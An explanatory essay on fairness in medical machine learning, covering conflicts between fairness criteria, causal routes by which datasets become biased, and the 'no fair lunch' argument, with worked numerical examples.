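His argument uses coin flips, as in this simplified version with different numbers. Each of 20 people in one room flips a biased coin. Ten of the coins have a 90% chance of landing heads, and ten have a 10% chance. A second room has the same setup, but the chances are 60% and 40%. The expected share of heads is 50% in both rooms. An algorithm reads each coin's bias and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It doesn't use the room in its predictions, and no algorithm could do better. But because the coins in the second room are harder to predict,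 the true positive rate is 90% in the first room and 60% in the second, and the false positive rate is 10% in the first and 40% in the second.

Hedden accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness but denies that it is unfair in itself. His argument concerns predictions, and he allows that people can use fair predictions unfairly. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply in which Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

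In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman (2020) defends error rates on different grounds. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how we treat people. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. If the ratio differs, the decision-maker may be weighing the two errors differently for each group, for instance by tolerating more false positives for one group to avoid false negatives. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself, so her position is compatible with Long's and Hedden's examples.

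The ratio of false positives to false negatives can be equal across groups when calculated from rates but differ when calculated from numbers of patients. In the running example, both groups have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, so the ratio of rates gives no cause for suspicion. But in numbers of patients, group 0 has 80 false alarms and 40 missed cases, a ratio of 2, while group 1 has 90 and 20, a ratio of 4.5.

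In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that whether the conflict can be avoided depends on how people use the scores. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which in their examples means leaving one group worse off than another.

In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that estimates how likely they are to enjoy each film. Enjoying a film is worth +1, disliking it −1 and not watching it 0, so they should watch a film if the chance is above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob watches films he dislikes, skips films he would have enjoyed and ends up worse off. Equal error rates would not solve this. If men's mistakes involve films they have a 10% chance of enjoying and women's involve films with a 40% chance, men lose an average of 0.8 per mistake and women lose 0.2.

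In the other example, a judge uses different thresholds for men and women to equalize their error rates. The label "high risk" then corresponds to different actual risks for men and women, which violates calibration. But men and women who would not have reoffended are equally likely to stay in prison, so Loi and Heitz see no discrimination.

This conclusion depends on averaging the harm only over people who would not have reoffended. Suppose these people make up half of the men and three quarters of the women, and 20% of them stay in prison in each group. Then 10% of all men and 15% of all women suffer the harm. Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a note that the harms can differ if one averages over everyone.

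The distinction also applies to medicine. A patient who uses her own risk score to decide about surgery needs a calibrated score, as Ann and Bob do. A hospital that rations follow-up scans according to a flag is more like the judge. Even the calibration requirement has critics. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we do not regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias.

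Long and Hedden show that equal error rates are not always necessary for fairness. The rates still matter, because both accept that a gap can be evidence of a problem, and Loi and Heitz's examples suggest that the right criterion depends on the decision.

### Longer lists of criteria

Adding more criteria does not resolve the conflict. As long as the two groups' data differ, satisfying every criterion on a finite list still leaves some other criterion violated. Matsui Smola and Smola call this result the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

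The proof represents all the data about each group as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, with an arrow connecting the two groups' points. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of patients flagged, and corresponds to a direction in this space. The groups satisfy the criterion if the arrow does not extend in that direction, just as a vertical pole does not extend north. A finite list of criteria covers only some of the directions, so two groups can satisfy every criterion on the list and still differ in a direction that nobody checked. A criterion that measures along the arrow itself will always detect the difference.

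Suppose every patient in one group has a risk score of 0.3, while half of the patients in a second group score 0.1 and half score 0.5. The average scores are equal, but a threshold of 0.4 flags nobody in the first group and half of the patients in the second.

A longer list of criteria has the same weakness. Suppose the list has ten criteria and we sort patients into 12 types. A second group with a different mix of types passes every check if its shares satisfy 11 equations, one for each criterion and one requiring the shares to add up to 100%. There are 12 unknown shares, so some change to the mix always satisfies all 11 equations.

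The theorem applies only to data that can take infinitely many values. If there are only d possible values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to prove that two groups are the same. A flag has only two values, so comparing the true and false positive rates is enough to show whether a classifier satisfies equalized odds. A hospital that cares about a few specific rates can check them all, but it cannot conclude that the groups do not differ in any other way.

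Checking more criteria helps because it reduces the largest difference that can go undetected. The best criteria to check first are those along which patients vary most. After the best m criteria, the remaining difference is at most 2√λ, where λ is the variance along the most variable direction still unchecked. If these variances fall in proportion to 1/m², doubling the number of criteria halves the worst case. On COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria. However, these criteria are directions calculated from the data, and this bound is not guaranteed for a list of familiar metrics such as true positive rate and PPV.

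### Removing group information from the features

Fair representation learning aims to remove the differences between the groups' data that cause the violations. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this cannot fully succeed when base rates differ. In that case, features that satisfy both independence and separation carry no information about who is ill.

The reason is that the arithmetic that made demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for a flag also applies to every property of the features. Any property that meets both conditions must be equally common among ill and healthy patients, which makes it useless for diagnosis. Features that meet only one condition can still be useful.

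Removing only part of the group information leaves some predictive signal. For a yes-or-no decision, the signal is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and it can be no larger than

(gap in share flagged + larger gap in error rates) / (gap in base rates).

The example classifier flags 24% of one group and 17% of the other, with no gap in error rates. The base rates are 10 points apart, so its signal can be at most 7/10, or 0.70. It reaches that limit, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. To halve the gap in flags without creating a gap in error rates, the developers would have to halve the signal too, for example by ignoring the scans of a random half of the patients.

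Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair feature methods on two income datasets and COMPAS data. No result exceeded the limit, and most were well below it, so these methods gave up more signal than they had to. In the same datasets, a decision rule with exactly equal error rates lost signal only in the group that was easier to predict.

### Is every violated criterion an injustice?

Matsui Smola and Smola use the word "unfairness" for any remaining difference between the groups' data, and they conclude that unfairness comes from the data, not the algorithm. But patient groups can differ for legitimate reasons, such as the age difference in the earlier example. Matsui Smola and Smola note that whether a difference matters depends on the application, and they recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people affected.

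A fairness criterion can omit differences that matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of cancers in both men and women, but the cancers it misses are mostly slow-growing in men and mostly aggressive in women. The classifier satisfies equal opportunity, but women are still worse off. To notice this, someone has to know that tumor type affects survival and that the records distinguish the types, neither of which can be inferred from the classifier's error rates.

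## How does a medical dataset become biased?

A medical dataset can become biased through the choice of patients, the way their disease appears on a scan, or the way people and programs label it. Jones and colleagues trace these routes with causal diagrams. They build on Castro and colleagues, who classified how datasets can differ from one another, for example in the prevalence of a disease, its appearance or the policy for labeling it, and apply the same ideas to patient groups within a single dataset.

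### The condition for an unbiased dataset

As defined earlier, a dataset is unbiased if the traces of group membership in a scan (X_A) do not help to predict the label once the signs of disease (X_Z) are known. Jones and colleagues' full condition also takes selection into account:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A, S = 1) = P(Y | X_Z, S = 1),

where S = 1 restricts the comparison to patients who entered the dataset.

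Suppose the only sign of a lung disease is a shadow on the scan. In each of two patient groups, 20% of patients are ill, the shadow appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and all labels are correct. Of 1,000 patients in either group, 160 ill and 80 healthy people have the shadow. A patient with a shadow therefore has a 67% chance of being labeled ill, and a patient without one has a 5% chance. Knowing the patient's group changes neither figure, so the dataset is unbiased.

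A dataset can meet this condition even if its scans clearly reveal group membership. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR*, trained a classifier to predict race from heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White people. The classifier was right 96% of the time. Its accuracy was still 91% when the heart was blurred out, but fell to 55%, close to chance, when the scans were cropped tightly around the heart. Most of the information about race came from outside the heart, such as from the fat under the skin. Such information makes a dataset biased only if it helps to predict the label.

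### Three links that break the condition

The simplest unbiased diagram has three arrows. The disease affects its signs (Z → X_Z) and the label (Z → Y), and group membership affects the traces (A → X_A). No path connects X_A to Y. Jones and colleagues show that a link from A to any of the other three variables creates one:

- **Prevalence disparity** (A → Z): P(Z | A = 0) ≠ P(Z | A = 1). The condition occurs at different rates in the two groups. The traces hint at the group, and the group hints at the chance of disease.
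- **Presentation disparity** (A → X_Z): P(X_Z | Z, A = 0) ≠ P(X_Z | Z, A = 1). The same condition looks different in the two groups. X_Z is now a collider, a common effect of group and disease, so conditioning on it links the two.
- **Annotation disparity** (A → Y): P(Y | Z, A = 0) ≠ P(Y | Z, A = 1). Patients with the same condition get different labels. The traces hint at the group, and the group hints at the labeling standard.

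In the example of the shadow, each disparity changes what the same scan implies about the label in group 1:

| Change in group 1 | Labeled ill, with shadow | Labeled ill, without shadow |
|---|---|---|
| None (same as group 0) | 67% | 5% |
| Prevalence: 10% are ill, not 20% | 47% | 2% |
| Presentation: 40% of ill patients have the shadow, not 80% | 50% | 14% |
| Annotation: a quarter of ill patients are labeled healthy | 50% | 4% |

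In the last three rows, a model that can tell the groups apart will predict the labels better than one that cannot.

A difference in prevalence matters only when the signs leave some doubt about the diagnosis. If every ill patient had the shadow and no healthy patient did, the scan would settle the diagnosis, and the base rate wouldn't matter. An annotation disparity would still break the condition, because two patients with the same clear signs could get different labels.

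### Prevalence disparities

Jones and colleagues use the example of predicting patient outcomes from brain MRI to illustrate a direct link, here between age and Alzheimer's disease. Age is a risk factor for the disease, so older patients in the dataset have it more often.

In their contrasting example, a model predicts biopsy results from pictures of skin lesions, and patients from different racial groups have unequal access to healthcare. People appear in the dataset only if they can get to a dermatology clinic, so access acts as the selection node S.

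Unequal access alone would only make one group smaller in the dataset. For that group's recorded prevalence to change, selection must also depend on the disease (A → S ← Z). This could happen if people with poor access, such as those who live far from the clinic, came only when a lesion worried them.

Doctors' decisions can also bias a dataset. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, researchers asked dermatologists whether they would refer patients for biopsy. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare and potentially life-threatening cancer, they chose biopsy less often when the patient had dark skin. For atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema, they chose it more often. If clinics follow the same pattern, a dataset with biopsy labels will contain too few lymphomas and too much eczema among dark-skinned patients. For most of the other diseases,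 the study found no significant difference in referrals by skin tone.

### Presentation disparities

Jones and colleagues give two examples of a presentation disparity. Breast cancer manifests differently in men and women because of natural differences in breast density. Hospitals in different places also refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of their disease, so patients with the same condition have more advanced signs in one location than in another.

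A model trained on the ultrasound data can use scanner artifacts to identify where an image was taken, and then make different predictions from the same signs depending on the location. If all the hospitals later adopted one referral policy, the artifacts would still identify the location, but the location-specific predictions would be wrong.

Some differences in equipment can also create a presentation disparity directly. A scanner that blurs small lesions changes X_Z as well as X_A, so the same disease looks different in the group scanned with it. A scanner that only leaves a faint mark in the corner of every image adds to X_A without changing X_Z, so it doesn't create this disparity.

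Selection produces a presentation disparity when an ill patient's chance of entering the dataset depends on both their group and their signs. Suppose doctors enroll ill patients from group 1 only if the shadow is visible, but enroll healthy patients regardless. Every ill patient from group 1 in the dataset then has the shadow, compared with 80% of ill patients from group 0. Among patients without a shadow in the dataset, none from group 1 are labeled ill, compared with 5% from group 0.

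Selecting on the signs alone would not break the condition. If the clinic for group 1 enrolled everyone with a shadow and half of those without one, whether ill or healthy, the chances of illness would remain 67% and 5%. Castro and colleagues note more generally that selection that depends only on the image does not change the relationship between image and label. The ill patients in group 1 would show the shadow more often than those in group 0, but recognizing the group would not improve a model's predictions. A difference in appearance among the ill therefore does not by itself show that a dataset is biased.

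### Annotation disparities

Doctors can reasonably apply different diagnostic standards to different groups. Jones and colleagues give the example of diagnosing osteoporosis from CT scans. The prevalence of osteoporosis and similar diseases depends on age, so doctors may give two patients with the same signs different diagnoses if one is much older.

Rules for interpreting bone density make a similar distinction. *Body composition in male hypogonadism*, a review of bone and body scans, explains that doctors use the T-score for postmenopausal women and for men aged 50 or older. A T-score of −2.5 or lower, meaning a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below that of a reference population, is consistent with osteoporosis. For younger men and premenopausal women, guidance discourages using the term on the basis of bone density alone. Two men with the same low bone density, one aged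 45 and the other 55, can therefore have different labels in their records.

In the second example, a program extracts labels from radiologists' written reports. Suppose developers trained the program on far more English than Spanish text, so it misreads Spanish reports more often. Chest X-rays from patients in Spanish-speaking areas then get less accurate labels. An image classifier trained on these labels can learn to associate each area's scanner with the label errors found there, even without access to the reports.

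This example is hypothetical, and language may not be the main problem. *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* tested programs that extract information from discharge summaries in several languages. Performance differed mainly because of reporting practices, such as how long, structured and detailed the summaries were. If the same is true here, label quality would still differ between groups of patients, but a better translation program might not help.

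Even if annotators treat everyone alike, selection can create an annotation disparity when a patient's group and label both affect whether their record is included (A → S ← Y). Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in each group are ill, and annotators wrongly label 20 of those 200 healthy. The hospital that serves group 0 submits every record, while the hospital that serves group 1 submits every record labeled ill but only half of those labeled healthy. The dataset then includes 180 correctly labeled and 10 mislabeled ill patients from group 1, an error rate of about 5%, compared with 10% in group 0.

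### Fair and unfair pathways

A dataset can be biased in this technical sense without being unjust. Jones and colleagues call a causal pathway fair if a model should use the information it carries, and unfair if a model should ignore it or training should counteract it. To tell them apart, they suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which hospitals use the model, and asking whether the link between group and label would still exist. If not, the pathway is probably unfair.

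In such a setting, age would still raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and breast density would still differ between men and women. Unequal access to dermatology, inconsistent ultrasound referrals and poor labels for some languages would disappear. Jones and colleagues treat the link in the osteoporosis example as fair, but because this depends on where the model is used, they warn developers to check whether the new hospitals use the same diagnostic criteria as those in the training data.

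Under this test, the fairest model is the one that predicts best on a dataset, real or hypothetical, from which all unfair pathways have been removed. Jones and Glocker describe a process in which researchers specify a causal diagram and an expert in the field judges whether each pathway in it is fair. The expert is needed because the fair and unfair examples in each pair can produce the same observations, so the data alone cannot show which pathways are unfair.

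Some of these judgments are ethical. Access to dermatology will probably still be unequal when a hospital installs the model, so if we tested the pathway against the conditions we expect, we would classify it as fair. The test classifies it as unfair only if someone first decides that an unbiased setting includes equal access.

Jones and colleagues suggest three questions to guide the decision. Do we expect the disparity to persist where hospitals will use the model? Does a known biological mechanism cause it? Would a medical ethicist consider it appropriate to use the sensitive information?

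Suppose a lung disease is more common in one group because its members live near polluted roads. The cause is social and arguably unjust, but the extra illness is real, and a diagnostic model that ignored it could underestimate these patients' risk. An ethicist might accept using this link for diagnosis but object if an insurer used the same model to set prices. The causal diagram would be the same in both cases, so whether using the link is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the prediction.

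### Several mechanisms at once

Each of the examples has one pathway between group and label, but real datasets may have several. According to *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, melanoma affects about 30 light-skinned patients in the United States for every dark-skinned one. It also presents somewhat differently in dark skin, and doctors tend to diagnose it later in dark-skinned patients, partly because its rarity in this group makes them less aware of it. The biological differences may be fair pathways. Late diagnosis is more likely an unfair one, and it changes how the disease looks at the time of the scan. Images of a single disease can therefore contain both differences that a model should use and differences that it should not.

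*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) describes a similar problem in public collections of chest X-rays. In one collection, CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 are labeled "no finding" in each of the three racial groups compared. Among women under 40, the share is 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. Younger women may have less disease, the dataset may contain a different selection of them, or doctors may have missed more disease in some groups. The labels come from software that reads radiology reports, and it scored only 0.76 out of 1 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists' own annotations.

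Jones and colleagues knew of no method in image analysis that could handle fair and unfair mechanisms together. *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has since tried to address several pathways by adding synthetic images to the training data. Some images change a patient's apparent group but not the disease, and others change the disease but not the group. Using both kinds reduced the largest performance gaps between groups by an average of 35.8% compared with using synthetic images based on the disease alone.

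However, their causal diagram does not separate the true disease from its label, so it cannot represent an annotation disparity. It also attributes group differences in how a disease looks to the chain from group to disease to image. Under that chain alone, a disease would look the same in every group, so a presentation disparity needs another arrow. The method also aims to block every pathway from group membership, so it does not preserve the fair ones.

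### Hidden confounders

An unrecorded variable may affect both the traces of group membership and the signs of disease (X_A ← U → X_Z). For example, a scanner upgrade at some hospitals could change the background texture of the images and make small lesions easier to see. If the dataset does not record the upgrade, the texture will help to interpret the lesions for reasons the data do not show. Jones and colleagues expect this to resemble a presentation disparity, but it may be harder to detect and correct because the common cause is unobserved.

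Lee and colleagues could look for some confounders in their heart scans because they had records of each person's health and the date of the scan. Among Black participants, the year of the scan was the factor most clearly associated with the model's performance. Among White participants, no factor had a significant association. The analysis doesn't explain the association with scan year, and it couldn't test for factors missing from the records.

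### Tasks with a different causal structure

The diagrams above assume that the disease causes both the scan and the label. In segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumor, the label is usually an outline someone drew on the scan. Editing the scan would change the outline, so the arrows run from disease to image to label (Z → X → Y). *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) sketches a version of the annotation disparity for this structure. In that version, patients with the same visible signs get different labels depending on their group.

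When annotators outline images by hand, differences in appearance can lead to differences in annotation. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, describe how annotators often compensate for low contrast by drawing boundaries too generously or too tightly. This can affect particular skin tones in pictures of lesions, or particular tissue densities in radiology. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) considers a similar explanation for breast MRI, where tumors in younger patients may be harder to outline accurately.

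In the heart scans, bias from the images is difficult to separate from bias in the annotations. Ten experts drew the outlines under the same guidelines and without demographic information, yet a classifier given only these outlines predicted race correctly 74% of the time, compared with 96% for the scans. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between the groups lies in the images. But the 74% could reflect real differences in heart shape, differences in how the experts drew it, or both. Cropping the scans around the heart before training reduced but did not eliminate the gap in segmentation performance between Black and White participants.

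## Why can the same data call for opposite remedies?

In the running example, 200 of the 1,000 patients in group 0 have the label "ill", compared with 100 of 1,000 in group 1. The disease may be rarer in group 1, doctors may have missed half of that group's cases, or many of its ill people may never have reached the clinic. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, although the labels are the same. Jones and colleagues argue that every fairness metric and mitigation method therefore depends on assumptions about how the data arose, a problem they call "no fair lunch".

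### The argument in four steps

1. A remedy is right only relative to a target population, meaning the patients, real or hypothetical, on whom the model ought to perform well.
2. The target population depends on which causal pathways between group and label are real, and on which of those are fair for a model to use.
3. Different causal models can fit the same data.
4. A rule that uses only the data has to recommend the same remedy whichever causal model is true. If two of the models need different remedies, the rule is wrong under at least one of them.

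The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The easiest to dispute is the idea of a target population. A critic could hold that fairness means equal rates of positive predictions, whatever caused the difference between groups, so the right remedy is always the same. Jones and Glocker describe work that enforces equal rates in this way and ignores how well the model performs. This position is hard to defend in diagnosis, where equal rates can require telling healthy people that they are ill.

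The third premise is a factual claim, and a single example is enough to prove it.

### Three worlds with the same labels

Suppose the records for group 0 are correct and complete. Three different histories could have produced the records for group 1:

| World | What happened in group 1 | True prevalence | Right remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer disease | 100 of 1,000 people are ill | 10% | Change nothing |
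| Missed diagnoses | 200 of 1,000 people are ill, and doctors labeled half of them healthy | 20% | Relabel |
| Missing patients | 225 of 1,125 people are ill, and 125 of the ill never reached the clinic | 20% | Give each ill patient a weight of 2.25 |

The weight of 2.25 makes the 100 recorded cases count as 225, which restores the true proportion of 225 in 1,125.

To see what happens when developers choose the wrong remedy, suppose again that the only sign of the disease is a shadow, present in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. Suppose also that the mislabeled and missing patients are typical of the ill people in group 1. The next table gives the risk that a well-trained model would predict for a group 1 patient with a shadow.

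| | Rarer disease | Missed diagnoses | Missing patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk | 47% | 67% | 67% |
| Reported risk if developers change nothing | 47% | 33% | 47% |
| Reported risk if doctors diagnose all 1,000 patients again | 47% | 67% | 47% |
| Reported risk with a weight of 2.25 | 67% | 53% | 67% |

Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy when the risk is above 50%. If the disease really is rarer in group 1, a doctor using the weighted model orders biopsies for all 170 patients with a shadow, although 90 of them are healthy. If patients are missing from the data, a doctor using the unweighted model orders no biopsies for these patients, although their risk in the full population is 67%.

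Weighting is also wrong if doctors missed diagnoses, but the error is harder to notice because the weighted base rate is correct, at 20%. The reported risk is too low because 80 ill patients with a shadow still count as healthy.

A second diagnosis does no direct harm when it is the wrong remedy, but it wastes effort if the disease is rarer in group 1 and leaves the problem unsolved if patients are missing from the data. It also adds new information, whereas a program that has only the existing records can only guess which labels to change. If the disease were rarer in group 1 and the program switched 100 labels from healthy to ill, half of the group's positive labels would be wrong.

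Bernhardt and colleagues draw a similar distinction for chest X-rays. They say that reweighting, resampling or using different thresholds can correct for differences in prevalence if the ideal population is known. They consider new labels the most effective remedy for systematic underdiagnosis, and perhaps the only one.

A compromise weight of 1.5 does not solve the problem either. It would give a reported risk of 57% in the rarer-disease and missing-patients worlds, which is wrong in both. It might still be a sensible hedge, but choosing its size requires some idea of how likely each world is, and the records do not contain that information. The standard reweighing formula would set both groups' base rates to 15%, which is wrong in all three worlds.

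### Can the data reveal which world is real?

The scans cannot show whether the disease is rarer in group 1 or some of the group's patients are missing from the data. In both cases, the records for group 1 contain 80 ill patients with a shadow and 20 without, and 90 healthy patients with a shadow and 810 without. A million more records from the same clinic would have the same proportions.

Missed diagnoses do show up in the data. In that world, 18% of the people labeled healthy in group 1 have a shadow (160 of 900), compared with 10% in group 0. The share is higher because 80 of those 160 people are ill. A developer who noticed the excess might suspect that doctors had missed some cases.

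The excess could also occur without any missed diagnoses. Suppose the disease is rarer in group 1, every label is correct, and an old, harmless infection has left similar shadows in 160 of the 900 healthy people. The counts of scans and labels would be the same as in the missed-diagnosis case, but no labels would need correcting. The scans can reveal missed diagnoses only if sick people's scans look the same in both groups and healthy people's do too, which cannot be checked from the records.

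Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, treat this problem formally. They study conditions such as intimate partner violence, for which an estimated 25% of true cases receive a diagnosis. Without further assumptions, they explain, data cannot distinguish a rare condition from an underreported one. Their method estimates how much more common the condition is in one group than in another, under three assumptions:

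- Every positive label is correct.
- Within a group, all ill people are equally likely to receive a diagnosis.
- The same symptoms imply the same chance of disease in every group.

The chance that a patient with symptoms x in group a has a positive label is then

P(Y = 1 | x, a) = P(Z = 1 | x) × c_a,

where c_a is the share of the group's true cases that doctors diagnose. In the missed-diagnosis records, 67% of group 0 patients with a shadow have a positive label, compared with 33% in group 1. Without a shadow, the figures are 5.3% and 2.6%. Group 1's rate is half of group 0's in both cases, so the method concludes that doctors find cases half as often in group 1 and that the disease is equally common in the two groups. It cannot estimate the actual prevalence, because doctors may be missing cases in group 0 as well.

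The method would give the same answer in the harmless-infection world, where the disease is actually half as common in group 1. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest checking the assumptions by comparing the method's fit with that of a less restricted model, but acknowledge that such checks cannot catch every error. Here the method fits the records perfectly, so the check would find nothing wrong.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify bias from the data. It assumes that people with the same features have the same true risk in both groups, then works out the pattern that mislabeling and selection should each leave. If mislabeling depends only on group and true label, plotting one group's recorded risks against the other's gives a straight line. If selection depends only on group and label, the odds of a positive label in one group are a constant multiple of the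 odds in the other.

In the missing-patients world, the odds of illness are 2.25 times as high in group 0 as in group 1, both with and without a shadow, which fits the selection pattern. In the missed-diagnosis world, the odds are 4 times as high with a shadow and about 2.1 times as high without one, so selection alone cannot explain those records. The test cannot distinguish the missing-patients world from the rarer-disease world, because their records are the same. The assumption that equal features mean equal risk rules out the rarer-disease world before the test begins.

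The result can also depend on the analyst's view of a fair world. In one invented dataset from the study, women at every degree level receive positive labels at two thirds of the rate for men with the same degree. Mislabeling can explain this if men and women with the same degree are equally deserving, but not if men and women are equally deserving overall, because correcting the labels could raise the women's rate to at most 41%, compared with 71% for men. Favier and colleagues note that their tests require exact knowledge of the recorded risk for every combination of features, and that some of the conditions are unrealistically strict.

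Testing the model on held-out records from the same dataset does not help, because those records contain the same distortion. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to underdiagnose one group may show no disparity on such a test, while a fair model appears to make errors.

Selection can mislead in a similar way. In the missing-patients world, the correct model predicts an average risk of 20% for group 0 and 15.7% for group 1 on the clinic's records, even though the disease is equally common in both groups. Favier and colleagues prove that a gap like this generally remains when selection disadvantages only one group. Developers who adjusted the model until the gap disappeared would overcorrect.

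### Related results

The name "no fair lunch" alludes to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, all optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others. Jones and colleagues cite this work for the claim that no model can perform perfectly in every possible deployment setting.

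The comparison is loose because the theorems average over every conceivable problem. Most of these problems have no pattern to learn, so the theorems have little bearing on realistic cases. The fairness argument does not depend on such an average, since it requires only a few plausible worlds that would produce the same records.

Hardt and colleagues constructed two such worlds in 2016. In one, a lender has information about applicants, such as their financial activity, which is related to their group only through whether they will repay. The most accurate score combines this information with a bonus or penalty for group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other world, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, and the most accurate score is wealth alone.

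Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, repayment and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. The score therefore violates equalized odds in both. Correcting the violation removes the group penalty in the first world but introduces one in the second, where equally wealthy applicants from different groups would get different scores. Access to the underlying features hardly helps unless someone knows what the features mean or makes causal assumptions about them.

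Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace disagreements about fairness to beliefs about qualities that nobody can observe directly. A decision should depend on these qualities, such as an applicant's ability, but only measurements of them, such as test scores, are available. If the measurements are believed to be close to the truth ("what you see is what you get"), a fair method gives similar decisions to people with similar measurements. If groups are believed not to differ in the underlying qualities ("we're all equal"), a fair method should give them similar decisions overall.

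Each method can do harm if the belief behind it is false. If the groups really differ, equalizing decisions between them disadvantages the better-qualified group. If the measurements exaggerate a difference, relying on them carries the exaggeration into the decisions. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same two beliefs to predictions of reoffending, where analysts must assume how well recorded arrests reflect actual offenses.

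The rarer-disease world matches the first belief. Missed diagnoses and missing patients both match the second but need different remedies, so a belief about equality is not enough to choose a remedy. The truth can also lie between the two beliefs. If 150 people in group 1 were ill and doctors missed 50 of them, the groups would really differ, but by less than in the records.

Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" as a policy choice. For example, a college might decide to disregard differences that come from unequal schooling. This does not work well for diagnosis, because deciding to regard two groups as equally ill does not change how ill they are.

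Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, approach the problem by asking how to explain an observed gap between groups. Their example draws on admissions at Berkeley, where the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. They describe two models that produce this gap:

| | Department affects admission | Gender affects admission |
|---|---|---|
| Share applying to sciences | 70% of men, 50% of women | 70% of men, 50% of women |
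| Admission rate, sciences | 80% | 24% of men, 10% of women |
| Admission rate, arts and humanities | 10% | 24% of men, 10% of women |
| Overall admission rate | 59% of men, 45% of women | 24% of men, 10% of women |

Only the second model involves direct discrimination. The example proves that the size of a gap cannot identify its cause. It does not prove the broader claim that the full data cannot either, because comparing men and women within each department would show which model was wrong. For that claim, Plečko and Bareinboim rely on the causal hierarchy theorem, an earlier result which implies that observational data alone almost never determine what would have happened if a person had belonged to a different group.

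The "fundamental problem of causal fairness analysis" is to split an observed gap into parts, one for each kind of pathway, so that each part is zero whenever its pathway is absent. This is a problem to solve, not an impossibility theorem, and one approach is to add assumptions in the form of a causal diagram, which can be quite simple. Jones and colleagues describe their argument as closely related, and it also requires someone to supply the causal assumptions.

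### How this differs from the conflict between criteria

The theorems about fairness criteria hold whatever caused the base rates to differ, while "no fair lunch" is about not knowing the cause. If developers knew the cause, they would know which remedy to choose.

Equal base rates can remove the conflict between criteria but still leave the cause uncertain. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in group 1 were ill and doctors missed 100 of them. The recorded base rate would be 20% in both groups, and developers might see nothing to correct.

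The two results also differ in formality. Jones and colleagues offer an argument supported by earlier work, without a theorem of their own. The conclusion is secure for anything developers compute from the dataset alone. The records are identical in the rarer-disease and missing-patients worlds, so a model trained on them in the same way cannot output 47% in one and 67% in the other. But the conclusion does not cover collecting new data. A hospital that accurately tested everyone in both groups, including people who had never visited the clinic, would get the right answer in all three worlds.

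### Can outside evidence settle the question?

Further testing can often show, at least in part, whether the labels are wrong. Suppose the hospital gives a definitive test to 90 randomly chosen group 1 patients whose records say they are healthy. About 10 of them will be ill if doctors missed half of the cases, and none will be if the labels are correct. This would also rule out the harmless infection as an explanation for the extra shadows. However, the test has to be equally reliable in both groups, and the hospital may not be able to justify a biopsy on people who seem healthy.

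A survey of group 1 outside the clinic would show whether the disease is rarer in that group or patients are missing from the data. It would find a prevalence of 10% if the disease is rarer and 20% if patients are missing. Retesting the patients already in the data would not distinguish the two, because people who never came to the clinic have no records to check.

Data from a second hospital may be easier to obtain but harder to interpret. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) presents tests for comparing a model's original data with a small dataset from a new site. Analysts first draw a simplified causal diagram. For each variable, they then use a conditional independence test to check whether its distribution differs between the sites after adjusting for its causes in the diagram.

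Schrouff and colleagues tested a model that identifies skin conditions. They trained it on 12,024 cases from the United States, where its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. Their tests indicated that the patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions at a given age and sex, and the images all differed between the two datasets, so correcting for only one kind of change would not have been enough.

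Tests like these can locate a change without showing its cause. Schrouff and colleagues note that the distribution of labels can change because the disease is more common at one site or the sites obtain their labels differently. If a second hospital recorded the disease in 20% of its group 1 patients, it might have sicker patients or more careful doctors. Knowing that the second hospital gave everyone a definitive test, for example, would make the comparison more useful to the developers. The method also starts from a causal diagram, so an error in the diagram can lead to the wrong conclusion.

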